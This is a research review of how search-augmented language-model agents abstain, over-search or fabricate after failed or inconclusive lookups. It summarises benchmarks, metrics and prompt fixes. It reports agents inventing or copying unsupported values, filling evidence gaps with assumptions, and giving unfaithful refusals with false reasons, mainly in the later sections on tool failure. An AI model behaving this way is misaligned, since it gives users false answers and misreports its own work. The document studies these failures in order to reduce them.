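# Abstaining after a failed or inconclusive search in language-model agents

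## What a search agent can do when its lookups fail

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by calling a search tool, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. Examples include chat assistants with web access and "deep research" products, which may spend many minutes on one question. When the results do not contain the answer, the agent can invent one, answer from memory, keep searching, or stop and report what it could not find. Stopping with such a report is a form of abstention. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention broadly as any response that deliberately withholds a direct answer, from a bare "I don't know" to partial information with no definite answer.

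### The loop and its budget

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced the design that search agents still commonly use. The model writes a thought about what to settle next, then an action such as a search query. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads on its next turn. The cycle repeats until the model chooses to finish and gives an answer. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, a method for training agents to admit when they do not know, write one whole attempt, or trajectory, as a sequence:

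r₁ a₁ o₁, r₂ a₂ o₂, …, rₙ y

Each r is a stretch of reasoning, each a is a search, each o is the set of results returned, and y is the final answer. The format doesn't require y to be based on any of the o's, so the endings can differ greatly.

Commercial systems run the same loop. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and comparative research can take ten or more. Every search costs money and uses up some of the limited text a model can read at once, so operators set a budget. Anthropic's setting caps the searches in a turn, and failed searches count toward the cap. The equivalent setting in OpenAI's *deep research* guide limits the total number of tool calls before the model returns a result. Researchers' budgets vary widely. Liu, Yin and colleagues allow three searches per question, and Xie and colleagues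 allow ten. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) let six agents run for up to 128 turns or 150 minutes.

A stopping rule is any condition that ends the search, and either the agent or the program around it can apply one. *MTA-Agent* (2026) uses both kinds. Its loop ends when the model signals that it should stop and states a confidence above 0.7. The loop also ends when two tool calls in a row fail, when the text grows too long, or after six cycles. Some designs show the agent its search budget, as in *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), where the prompt displays the searches used and remaining and each search counts as one unit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tracks separate budgets for queries and page visits, and its prompt tells the agent to write "None" if it cannot find the answer.

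Studies also differ in how they treat an agent that runs out of budget, so a run counted as unanswered in one might count as a right or wrong answer in another. Yao and colleagues gave their agent seven steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. If it had not answered by then, they fell back on the model's own knowledge, sampling 21 answers without search and taking the most frequent. Liu and Zhu recorded such runs as incomplete. These made up 0.7% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 38.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch, whose incomplete runs mostly overflowed the text limit. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), when agents were still using tools at the step limit, the experimenters replayed the record with the opening of an answer already filled in, so the model had to complete it. About 93% of those runs then produced an answer.

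### Why a miss looks like a hit

The original ReAct tool made some failed lookups visible. Given a name, it returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that title, or five similar titles if no such page existed. Most current tools rank passages rather than look up names. Hua and Xiao (2026) describe the usual method in *Semantics Delivery Network*. A program cuts the documents into passages of a few hundred words and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the query in the same way and returns the *k* passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Some passages are always the closest, so the tool returns *k* of them even when the collection doesn't contain the evidence.

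Ranking by shared words has the same defect. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested a word-matching engine over 21 million Wikipedia passages, and the engine returned five results whether or not the answer was there. Anthropic's tool returns an empty list when a search matches nothing, and reports errors separately with a code. But irrelevant matches are enough to fill the list. Few tools return a null result, an explicit message that the search found nothing reliable.

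### One question, five endings

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent is asked what year the architect of Tarnbeck town hall died. Its first query finds a local-history page, which says that Edwin Hallam designed the hall in 1887. Its second query, "Edwin Hallam architect died", returns five passages: the same local-history page, a note on a school that Hallam designed, two pages about other architects, and a biography of a footballer called Edwin Hallam who died in 1931. The architect died in 1909, and a biographical dictionary outside the collection has the date, but no page the agent can reach gives it.

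The agent can give a correct answer with a source only if the collection includes that dictionary. When the dictionary is added, a third query finds the entry, and the agent replies "1909" with a source.

The agent may then fabricate a year, meaning that it states as found something the results did not contain. It might take "1931" from the footballer's page and present it as a finding about the architect. A plausible passage makes fabrication easier. When Chandradevan and colleagues removed the answers from their collection and left the tool otherwise unchanged, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied a span of text from an irrelevant passage they had been shown.

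The agent can also supply a year from memory. If the dictionary was in the model's training data, the agent may correctly answer "1909", or it may miss by a year and answer "1908". The search results support neither answer, but a correctness score treats "1909" the same as an answer with a source. Designers disagree about whether answering from memory is a fault. The prompt in *One Policy, Any Budget* tells the agent to prefer its internal knowledge where possible and to search only for what it doesn't know.

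Another run tries "E. Hallam obituary", then "Hallam Tarnbeck architect death", then a dozen more variations until the budget runs out. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes a real case in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a two-step question and a broken search tool that still returned text. The model called every result irrelevant but kept searching until it had used up its budget.

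The agent's remaining option is to report that it did not find the year. A useful report would give Hallam's name, cite the page where the agent found it, and say that the searches turned up no date of death. Much of the research requires less detail. Liu, Yin and colleagues instruct their agents to output a fixed "I don't know", and *Budget-Aware Tool Use* uses "None". Both formats omit the half of the answer that the agent did find.

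### Why the answer did not turn up

In the town-hall example, the search for the year is a failed search because the queries returned nothing relevant to the date. It would be inconclusive if one page described Hallam opening a library in 1907 and another mentioned "the late Mr Hallam" in 1911, which would narrow the range without settling the year. It would also be inconclusive if one page gave 1908 and another gave 1909. Liu and Zhu make a similar distinction among runs that never reached a document sufficient for the answer. In 55–67% of these runs, depending on the agent, the searches found no relevant document. In the rest, they found related evidence but missed the part needed for the answer.

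Behind either kind of search there are four possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

An agent may miss an answer that is in the source. Liu and Zhu's main test set, BrowseComp-Plus, isolates this case because all 830 questions have answers in a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and human annotators marked which documents suffice. For five of the six agents, between 51.6% and 64.1% of errors came from runs that never retrieved a sufficient document. In the other errors, the agent retrieved at least one such document but still gave a wrong answer or none. All six agents used the same search engine, yet the average share of sufficient documents they retrieved ranged from 52.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 78.7% for GLM 5.1. Liu and Zhu attribute this difference to the agents' queries, which seems right given that nothing else in the retrieval differed. On the 366 questions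 where some agents retrieved a sufficient document and others did not, the agents that did were correct 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

Alternatively, the answer exists but is absent from this source, like the dictionary entry on Hallam. Chandradevan and colleagues create this situation, which they call an index hole, by deleting every passage that could answer a question. This is hard to do because the same fact often appears in several places. Of 748 questions from Google users that had passed the earlier checks and were answerable in the full collection, only 257 passed the last one. For the other 491, the answer still appeared among the 50 top-ranked passages after the main articles were removed. One missing page is therefore weak evidence that a question is unanswerable.

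Some answers are recorded nowhere, perhaps because nobody wrote down when Hallam died or because the register burned. Xie and colleagues include questions about the future in this group, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Sometimes the question is defective. Their examples are "How many eggs do tigers lay?", which falsely assumes that tigers lay eggs, and "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. The town-hall question would be ambiguous too if Tarnbeck had two town halls by different architects.

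The right response to a failed search depends on why it failed. If the source contains the answer but the query missed it, the agent should try a better query. If the source doesn't contain the answer, the agent should try a different one. If no record exists anywhere, it should stop, and if the question is defective, it should say what is wrong with it. These cases are hard to tell apart because the search can return the same irrelevant passages in all four. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* points out that a single useless result is weak evidence that a source has failed, since a reworded query may still succeed. Abstaining after one poor result would avoid a fabrication, but it would often be premature.

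### Accuracy, precision and abstention rate

Liu, Yin and colleagues sort final responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and compute three measures from the counts:

- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- precision = correct answers ÷ questions the agent chose to answer
- abstention rate = abstentions ÷ all questions

Suppose an agent faces 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 20. Its accuracy is 50%. It answers 80 questions, so its precision is 50/80, or 62.5%. Its abstention rate is 20%.

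Now suppose the agent guesses on those 20 questions and every guess is wrong. Accuracy stays the same, although users now receive 50 false answers instead of 30. A single lucky guess would even raise accuracy. Precision does fall, but an agent can get perfect precision by answering one easy question and abstaining on the other 99. Liu, Yin and colleagues combine the two measures in a reliability score, which weights precision by the share of questions the agent answered and accuracy by the share it abstained on. The original agent scores 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 60%.

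| Agent | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Precision | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 62.5% | 60% |
| Guesses wrongly instead of abstaining | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers one question only | 1 | 0 | 99 | 1% | 100% | 2% |

Accuracy and precision also diverge in real agents. Liu, Yin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a version that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers (an outcome reward). Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, while precision rose only from 50.76% to 53.24%. On the test's 80 questions, a small sample, the original model gave 33 correct answers and 32 wrong ones and abstained 15 times, while the trained version gave 41 correct answers and 36 wrong ones and abstained 3 times. Accuracy doesn't reflect the four additional wrong answers because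 it counts wrong answers and abstentions alike.

Liu and Zhu count runs that end without any answer as failures, which gives Tongyi DeepResearch an accuracy of 52.2%. It was correct in 84.1% of the runs it completed. Part of that gap is because the questions it never finished were harder, and the other five agents also did worse than usual on them. The 84.1% figure therefore overstates how accurate it would be if it always finished.

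None of these measures shows whether an agent abstains on the right questions. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions are unanswerable. One agent abstains on exactly those and gets 30 of the other questions wrong. Another abstains on 20 answerable questions, gives false answers to all 20 unanswerable ones and gets 10 other questions wrong. Both match every figure in the first row of the table. Xie and colleagues distinguish such agents by measuring answer accuracy on the answerable questions and abstention accuracy on the unanswerable ones. Both agents have an answer accuracy of 50/80, but the first has an abstention accuracy of 100% and the second 0%.

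Accuracy in abstaining on unanswerable questions should be read alongside how often a system abstains on answerable ones. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports a small test of 51 questions, five of which had no answer in the document. Two systems fabricated nothing on those five. On the 46 answerable questions, one of the two, a simple text-search agent, never abstained, while the other abstained on eight.

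## Questions without an answer, and how access to search affects abstention

Testing whether an agent abstains on the right questions requires both answerable and unanswerable ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides such a mix for models without tools, drawing on 20 datasets and including more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The paper gives the example of a user who asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The 20 models tested often gave definite answers when a question lacked key details, and larger models did hardly better than smaller ones.

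Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer, much as a search agent may call its results useless and keep searching. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

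In a study presented at the computational-linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, Xie and colleagues found that access to search makes models less likely, on average, to abstain on questions without an answer, even though a search that finds nothing gives a model a new reason to abstain.

### The questions in OverSearchQA

Xie and colleagues built a test set called OverSearchQA, which has 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into three categories adapted from AbstentionBench:

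- Answer unknown (146 questions): questions about the future or unsolved problems, such as one that asks for the latest coordinates of Atlantis.
- False premise (192 questions): for example, a request for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat.
- Underspecified context (256 questions): for example, "Who was playing when the shooting started?", which doesn't identify the shooting.

The questions came from existing datasets, and the researchers reviewed them by hand because search can make an old label wrong. For example, they removed a question about when a television character died. The character was alive when the dataset's makers labelled the question unanswerable, but might have died in a later episode.

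They then looked for answerable questions of similar meaning and length, so that a difference in results would reflect answerability rather than topic or difficulty. Some source datasets already had suitable counterparts. For instance, the question about how many eggs tigers lay has a counterpart about how many cubs a tiger has. For the rest, a program compared each unanswerable question with three collections of answerable ones, retrieved the 30 closest in meaning and discarded those that were much longer or shorter.

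The language model GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, counting as an abstention any response that admitted ignorance, corrected the false premise or asked what the user meant. "Tigers don't lay eggs" therefore counts as an abstention. A human grader agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 84 of 100 sampled responses. The 16% disagreement is large compared with some of the effects below, although grading errors that are equally common with and without search would partly cancel out when the two conditions are compared.

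### Nine models with and without search

Nine models each answered the questions twice, once without tools and once with a tool that searched a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. The tool returned three passages per search.

| Model | Answer accuracy without search | Answer accuracy with search | Abstention accuracy without search | Abstention accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
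| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% | 71.7% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 71.3% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56.1% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7% | 72.1% | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% |

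Xie and colleagues report that search raised answer accuracy by 24.0% and lowered abstention accuracy by 12.8% in relative terms. Average answer accuracy rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and average abstention accuracy fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, a drop of seven percentage points. The 54.7% figure seems slightly too high, because the nine abstention scores without search average 53.6%, which would make the drop 5.9 points.

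More than half of the drop in abstention on unanswerable questions comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell 33.3 points with search. Without search, it abstained on more of these questions than any other model, but got only 35% of the answerable ones right. It may have been abstaining because it knew little, in which case the retrieved passages gave it information it could use to answer. The other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and three of them moved by less than a point. Answer accuracy rose much more consistently, by more than ten points for every model.

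Hermes3-3B also affects the comparison between categories. With search, abstention accuracy across all nine models fell from 65.0% to 60.4% on unknown answers, from 69.6% to 60.7% on false premises, and from 27.7% to 22.0% on underspecified questions. Xie and colleagues call the effect on underspecified questions the most severe, which is true in relative terms, though accuracy fell by more points on false premises. Without Hermes3-3B, accuracy didn't fall on unknown answers (63.1% to 63.5%), but it fell by about four points in each of the other two categories, where the question's wording is at fault.

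The paper's examples suggest how this happens. Without search, GPT-4o-mini replied to the cotton-rat question that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two real lizards, the Australian water dragon and the Chinese water dragon, and reversed the question by saying that they eat rodents. Llama-3.2-3B at first asked which shooting the user meant. With search, it described the 2004 shooting at a nightclub in Columbus, Ohio, and named the band on stage. In both cases the search returned something that roughly matched the question's wording, and the model stopped treating the question as defective.

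Some of the measured fall may come from the grading. A separate passage on search in the grader's instructions requires the model to stop searching and state that the question is fundamentally unanswerable. An agent that reports only that it found nothing might not pass, whereas a model without search can pass by saying that it doesn't know.

### More searches and more reasoning

Xie and colleagues also varied the cap on how many search turns o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could take with its built-in tool. As the cap rose from 0 to 19, abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Answer accuracy rose sharply with the first search and peaked at a cap of about seven. The average of the two accuracies rose from 57.4% with no search to 59.9% at a cap of one and 60.9% at three, then stayed level or slipped, ending at 60.1% at 19.

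Costs kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. The researchers measure cost in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and divide the total by the number of correct responses, counting a proper abstention as correct:

tokens per correct response = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ correct responses

The weights reflect typical prices. For o4-mini, the figure rose from 722 without search to 4,661 at a cap of three and 9,120 at a cap of 19. For o4-mini-deep-research, a research product built on the same model, it reached about 38,900. That product had the highest answer accuracy and the lowest abstention accuracy of the three OpenAI systems in that comparison.

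The researchers call this pattern over-searching, meaning that a model keeps searching after it could have given a correct response. To measure it, they took correct responses and removed searches from the end of the record one at a time to find the fewest that still led to a correct response. Across six models, the average was 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%. This is about one unnecessary search for every four questions, excluding questions the model got wrong.

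Reasoning effort had a much smaller effect on abstention than the number of searches did. When o4-mini went from low to high effort, its abstention accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions, and its answer accuracy rose by half a point. In the main comparison, the same model scored 49.2% at its default effort, higher than at any of the three effort settings, so something else in the set-up affected the score more than effort did. The clear effect of extra effort was to nearly triple the cost. Kirichenko and colleagues found mixed results when they varied the effort setting of o1, an earlier OpenAI model without search.

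### Passages that say the answer is unknown

A poor source can make models search more without making them abstain less. Xie and colleagues gave six of the models a collection of miscellaneous web pages with Wikipedia removed. Cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high as with the up-to-date Wikipedia, but abstention accuracy was almost the same (50.1% compared with 50.2%). Live web search gave the highest answer accuracy, 72.3%, and the lowest abstention accuracy, 46.5%. The researchers suggest that the web's many mixed signals make it hard for models to recognise an unanswerable question.

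GPT-4o-mini labelled each retrieved passage by whether it gave a reason to abstain, such as a statement that nobody knows the answer or that the question is flawed. When every passage retrieved for an unanswerable question gave such a reason, the six models abstained 89.4% to 98.6% of the time. When none did, they abstained 16.2% to 19.6% of the time. When only some did, abstention rates fell in between and were higher if most of the passages gave a reason.

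Such passages are scarce, probably because reference works mostly record what people know. They made up 13% to 22% of what five of the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. A model gets even less help when the collection has an index hole, because deleting an answer doesn't add a passage saying that it is missing.

The gap between 20% and 90% probably overstates the effect of the passages themselves. A search about Atlantis will readily find a page saying that its location is unknown, but no page is likely to say that a question about "the shooting" needs more detail. Even without search, models abstain far more often when the answer is unknown than when the question is underspecified. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the passages from the effect of the question type.

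Adding passages to the collection had a much smaller effect. For every question, the researchers added ten generated documents explaining why the information was unavailable, but average abstention accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the search tool may have ranked the new documents too low to return them, or that ordinary passages may have outnumbered them. Placing the same passage directly in the model's context would show how much it helps.

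### Prompts and earlier questions

Changing the instructions worked better than changing the collection. Xie and colleagues tried three prompts on the same six models, all of which had access to search. The first warned that the question might be unanswerable and told the model to reply "I don't know" if so. The second added five worked examples to the first. The third had the model judge whether the question was answerable before trying to answer it.

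| Change | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Warning with examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judging answerability first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Generated passages in the collection | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Search had lowered abstention accuracy by only about two points for these six models, so a sentence or two of instruction more than made up for it. Much of the failure to abstain therefore seems to be a default that instructions can change. However, the averages obscure some losses. Under the plain warning, Llama-3.3-70B gained 17.2 points in abstention accuracy but lost 5.5 in answer accuracy. The prompts also included worked examples that match the test's categories, an advantage that an ordinary user's instructions wouldn't have. These examples include questions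 about the American president in 2050, the capital of the moon, and the weather in an unspecified place. Even with them, the models failed to abstain on more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

Earlier questions in a conversation can make abstention better or worse. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns that all ended with the same test question. Abstention held steady or improved slightly when the earlier questions were unanswerable. It fell when they were mixed, and fell most when all of them were answerable. The test covered only one model, but the result matters for chat assistants because a user's earlier questions will usually have had answers.

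### Asking the user instead

When a question is underspecified, an agent can ask the user what they meant instead of guessing or abstaining. OverSearchQA counts a clarifying question as an abstention, but no user replies, so it can't show whether asking leads to a correct answer. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* with DiscoBench, 211 mostly Chinese-language tasks containing 463 deliberate ambiguities. A second language model plays the user.

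Each task is a chain of smaller questions, and the agent must end its turn on each one by asking the user for clarification or giving an answer. The first question in one chain is which game by the Chinese studio Pathea won an award. A search turns up two, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks which award the user means, the simulated user recalls its name, which identifies *Sandrock*. If the agent guesses *Portia*, the run ends.

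In 176 of the 463 ambiguities, as in this one, several people or things fit the description. Another 125 are factual errors, such as an invented nickname for a country. In 109 cases the missing detail is a date or version, and in 53 it is a standard or ranking. The researchers removed many candidate tasks whose problem was obvious from the wording alone. An agent usually has to search before it can see what to ask, whereas the vagueness of "the shooting" is obvious without a search.

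The best of the 11 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 40.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max only 12.3%. Ambiguity was a large part of the difficulty. On versions of the questions without it, Gemini reached 81.0% and Doubao 71.4%. When models asked questions, they usually asked about the right thing. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but it had identified the ambiguity at 94.7% of the steps where it asked.

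Tao and colleagues compared asking with guessing on 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models all reached. Models that searched and then asked got the step right 93.4% of the time on average. Those that guessed after three searches or fewer were right 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more than three were right 51.9% of the time. Many steps had only two or three candidates, so a guess would often be right by luck. The models chose when to ask, so they may have searched longest on the hardest steps, which alone could explain why guesses after longer searches were slightly less accurate. The large advantage of asking is more credible, though it is partly due to the simulated user, who always has the deciding clue.

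The agents missed many chances to ask, even though their standard prompt told them to whenever the search results didn't identify a single answer. Tencent's Hunyuan 3.0 searched and then asked on 22.6% of the 146 steps, the lowest share of any model, and Gemini did so on 54.8%, the highest. A prompt with an explicit warning about ambiguity raised average task accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as often under that prompt, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

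Models detected factual errors more readily than ambiguous descriptions. An invented nickname conflicts with the search results or matches nothing in them, whereas a description that fits two games gives the agent a plausible answer on its first search. In OverSearchQA, models with search similarly abstained on 60.7% of questions with false premises but only 22.0% of underspecified questions.

The two studies found different effects of reasoning effort. When Doubao went from medium to high effort, the share of ambiguities it caught rose from 37.2% to 47.3%, while more effort made o4-mini slightly less likely to abstain. Each result comes from a single model, and the tasks reward different behavior. More reasoning may help an agent compare the candidates it has found and work out what to ask, without making it more likely to stop when there is nobody to ask.

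## How agents turn partial evidence into a false answer

Sometimes an agent finds the right answer but guesses between it and another candidate. Often the search results don't contain the right answer at all, and the agent can still give a false one. It can copy a plausible item from an irrelevant passage, fill in a missing step between true findings, or claim a finding that no result contained.

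### Copying, gap-filling and invention

When the town-hall agent answers "1931", it has copied the year from the footballer's page. It can cite that page, and a user who follows the citation will find the year there. The user will catch the mistake only if they notice that the page is about a different man.

Gap-filling can happen even when every page the agent finds is accurate. Suppose the agent finds a directory that lists the architect Hallam as head of his firm in 1906 and a newspaper notice that his son took over in 1907. Both sources are correct and refer to the right Hallam. The agent answers that Hallam died in 1907, but he retired that year and died in 1909. Neither source mentions a death, so the agent inferred one and presented it as a finding.

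An agent can also invent evidence. It might say that a parish register gives 1905 when no search returned a register. A program could catch this by checking whether "1905" appears anywhere in the results. The same check would pass "1931" and "1907" because both years appear there.

*SearchAtlas* (2026) describes a case of gap-filling on a question from a set of hard web-research problems. The agent decided, without supporting evidence, that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It then kept collecting facts about them, even though some of these facts contradicted the question. The run scored high on an automatic measure of how well the agent had organised its evidence.

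Agents may fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions more often than they invent content outright. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents, including ones running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on updating the user documentation of software projects. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent had missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions. Only 6.1% contained fabricated content. However, these agents searched files instead of the web, and a page of documentation leaves more room for assumptions than a question whose answer is a year. When a question has a short answer and the search results contain many similar items, copying may be the most common error, as it was among the wrong answers in the index-hole study.

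### Tool failures with and without an error message

To isolate invention, an experiment must remove everything the agent could use to answer honestly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) does this using lookups in fictional company systems. Each item asks for an exact value, such as a bank account balance or a product's stock level. The model can't remember the value because it is fictional, and only one tool could supply it. The program forces the model to call that tool and returns the same unusable result every time.

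The test set covers 16 domains, including banking, flights and medical results, and eight types of failure. Each combination has eight items, which makes 1,024 in total. A judge model gives each response one of four labels. If the tool returned the unreadable string "#Zx!!" in place of a balance, the labels would apply as follows:

- Honest report: the model withholds the balance and says that the service returned an unreadable value.
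- Unfaithful refusal: the model withholds the balance but gives a false reason, such as that it has no access to account balances.
- Hedged: the model gives a value and warns that it may be corrupted.
- Fabrication: the model gives a value without a warning, either an invented one such as $4,182.30 or the string "#Zx!!" itself.

The dishonest rate is the share of responses labelled as fabrications or unfaithful refusals. Sethi and colleagues calculate it on 688 of the items. In the other 336, the tool was never meant to provide what was requested, so a refusal for that reason would be truthful.

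The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a "deployment" prompt, which told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, it was dishonest on 97 of the 688 items (14.10%), and all but one of these responses were fabrications. Under a neutral prompt without that instruction, the rate was 10.17%. The judge labeled only one of 5,111 responses as hedging.

The rate depended heavily on whether the tool reported its failure. The tool returns an error status in two of the eight failure types, and a status of "ok" with no usable value in the other six.

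| Result of the tool call | Status | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Value out of date or unavailable | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
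| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Under the deployment prompt, the model was dishonest on none of the 172 items where the tool returned an error status. It was dishonest on 18.8% of the other 516, where it had to work out from the content that the tool had failed.

The highest rates probably overstate the danger to users. A reply that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, but few people would mistake it for a real balance. Redacted and corrupted values account for 59 of the 97 dishonest responses, and the published rates don't separate repeated placeholders from invented numbers. The model was dishonest on seven of 86 items when the result contained no data, which is the case closest to a search that finds nothing.

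Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, also fabricated 6 to 17 percentage points more often under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one. All four models date from 2025. The judge came from the same family as the main model, and the researchers compared its labels with one human annotator's on only 30 responses.

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software package that supplies the loop and a standard prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine frameworks and found that none included instructions for when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts and found dishonest rates of 24.67% for CrewAI's, 13.41% for LlamaIndex's and 12.06% for smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt has the firmest instruction to give a final answer, which may explain its higher rate. The first two figures come from a simpler, single-turn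 procedure, so they aren't strictly comparable with the third.

The researchers then tested instructions to reduce the problem. The most effective one requires the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 items improving and one getting worse. Two instructions that told the model to verify the result, but gave it no failure status to report, lowered the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs an explicit alternative to answering. The most effective instruction also lists most of the benchmark's failure types, such as redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which may partly explain why it worked better.

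The same lines helped less when the researchers added them to the frameworks' own prompts. The rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI on the eight domains held back for testing, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents. Developers can also use the status line as a warning signal. The judge labelled the response honest more than 99.6% of the time when the model declared a failure, but the model fabricated in nearly half of the responses where it left the line out. Every result in the benchmark is unusable, so the tests can't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a usable one.

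### Partial data and the number of retries

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found that fabrication did not become more common as agents retried. This suggests that agents don't make things up mainly in order to finish when failed attempts and misleading text accumulate and the budget runs low, because those conditions should get worse with each retry.

The researchers gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made a tool fail at a chosen point. They used nine kinds of fault and designed every task so that the agent could reach the answer another way. A response counted as fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Across 2,100 runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6% and fabricated an answer in 17.3%.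 Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 19.0%.

Agents fabricated most often after a "partial success" fault, in which the tool returns incomplete or altered data and reports no error. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of partial-success runs, compared with 15.3% of runs in which the system denied them permission to read a file. In 84 of the 307 partial-success runs, the tool returned a type of output that the fault couldn't change, so the rate with truly incomplete data was probably higher.

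DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable agent overall, fabricated in 22 of its 81 partial-success runs (27.2%). Those 22 runs made up about three-quarters of all its fabrications.

Some faults persist no matter how often the agent retries. Kaynar and colleagues sorted the runs with these faults by how many times the agent retried a call that had visibly failed.

| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
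|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Fabrication was three times as common among agents that retried at most once as among those that retried three times or more. This difference is partly an artefact. A partial result doesn't look like a failure, so partial-success runs fall into the low-retry group almost regardless of what the agent did. If all of them are in that group, excluding them would lower its fabrication rate to about 15%. For denied permissions and missing logins, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% at every number of retries. None of these comparisons shows the increase in fabrication with more retries that the frustration account predicts.

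Kaynar and colleagues instead propose what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives and builds on it. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Agents repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether another try would have helped. Agents also chose whether to retry, and those that did had probably noticed a problem. Retrying may therefore reflect their suspicion without making them more honest.

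A controlled test gives stronger evidence because the researchers changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tasks and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and 0% with a denial.

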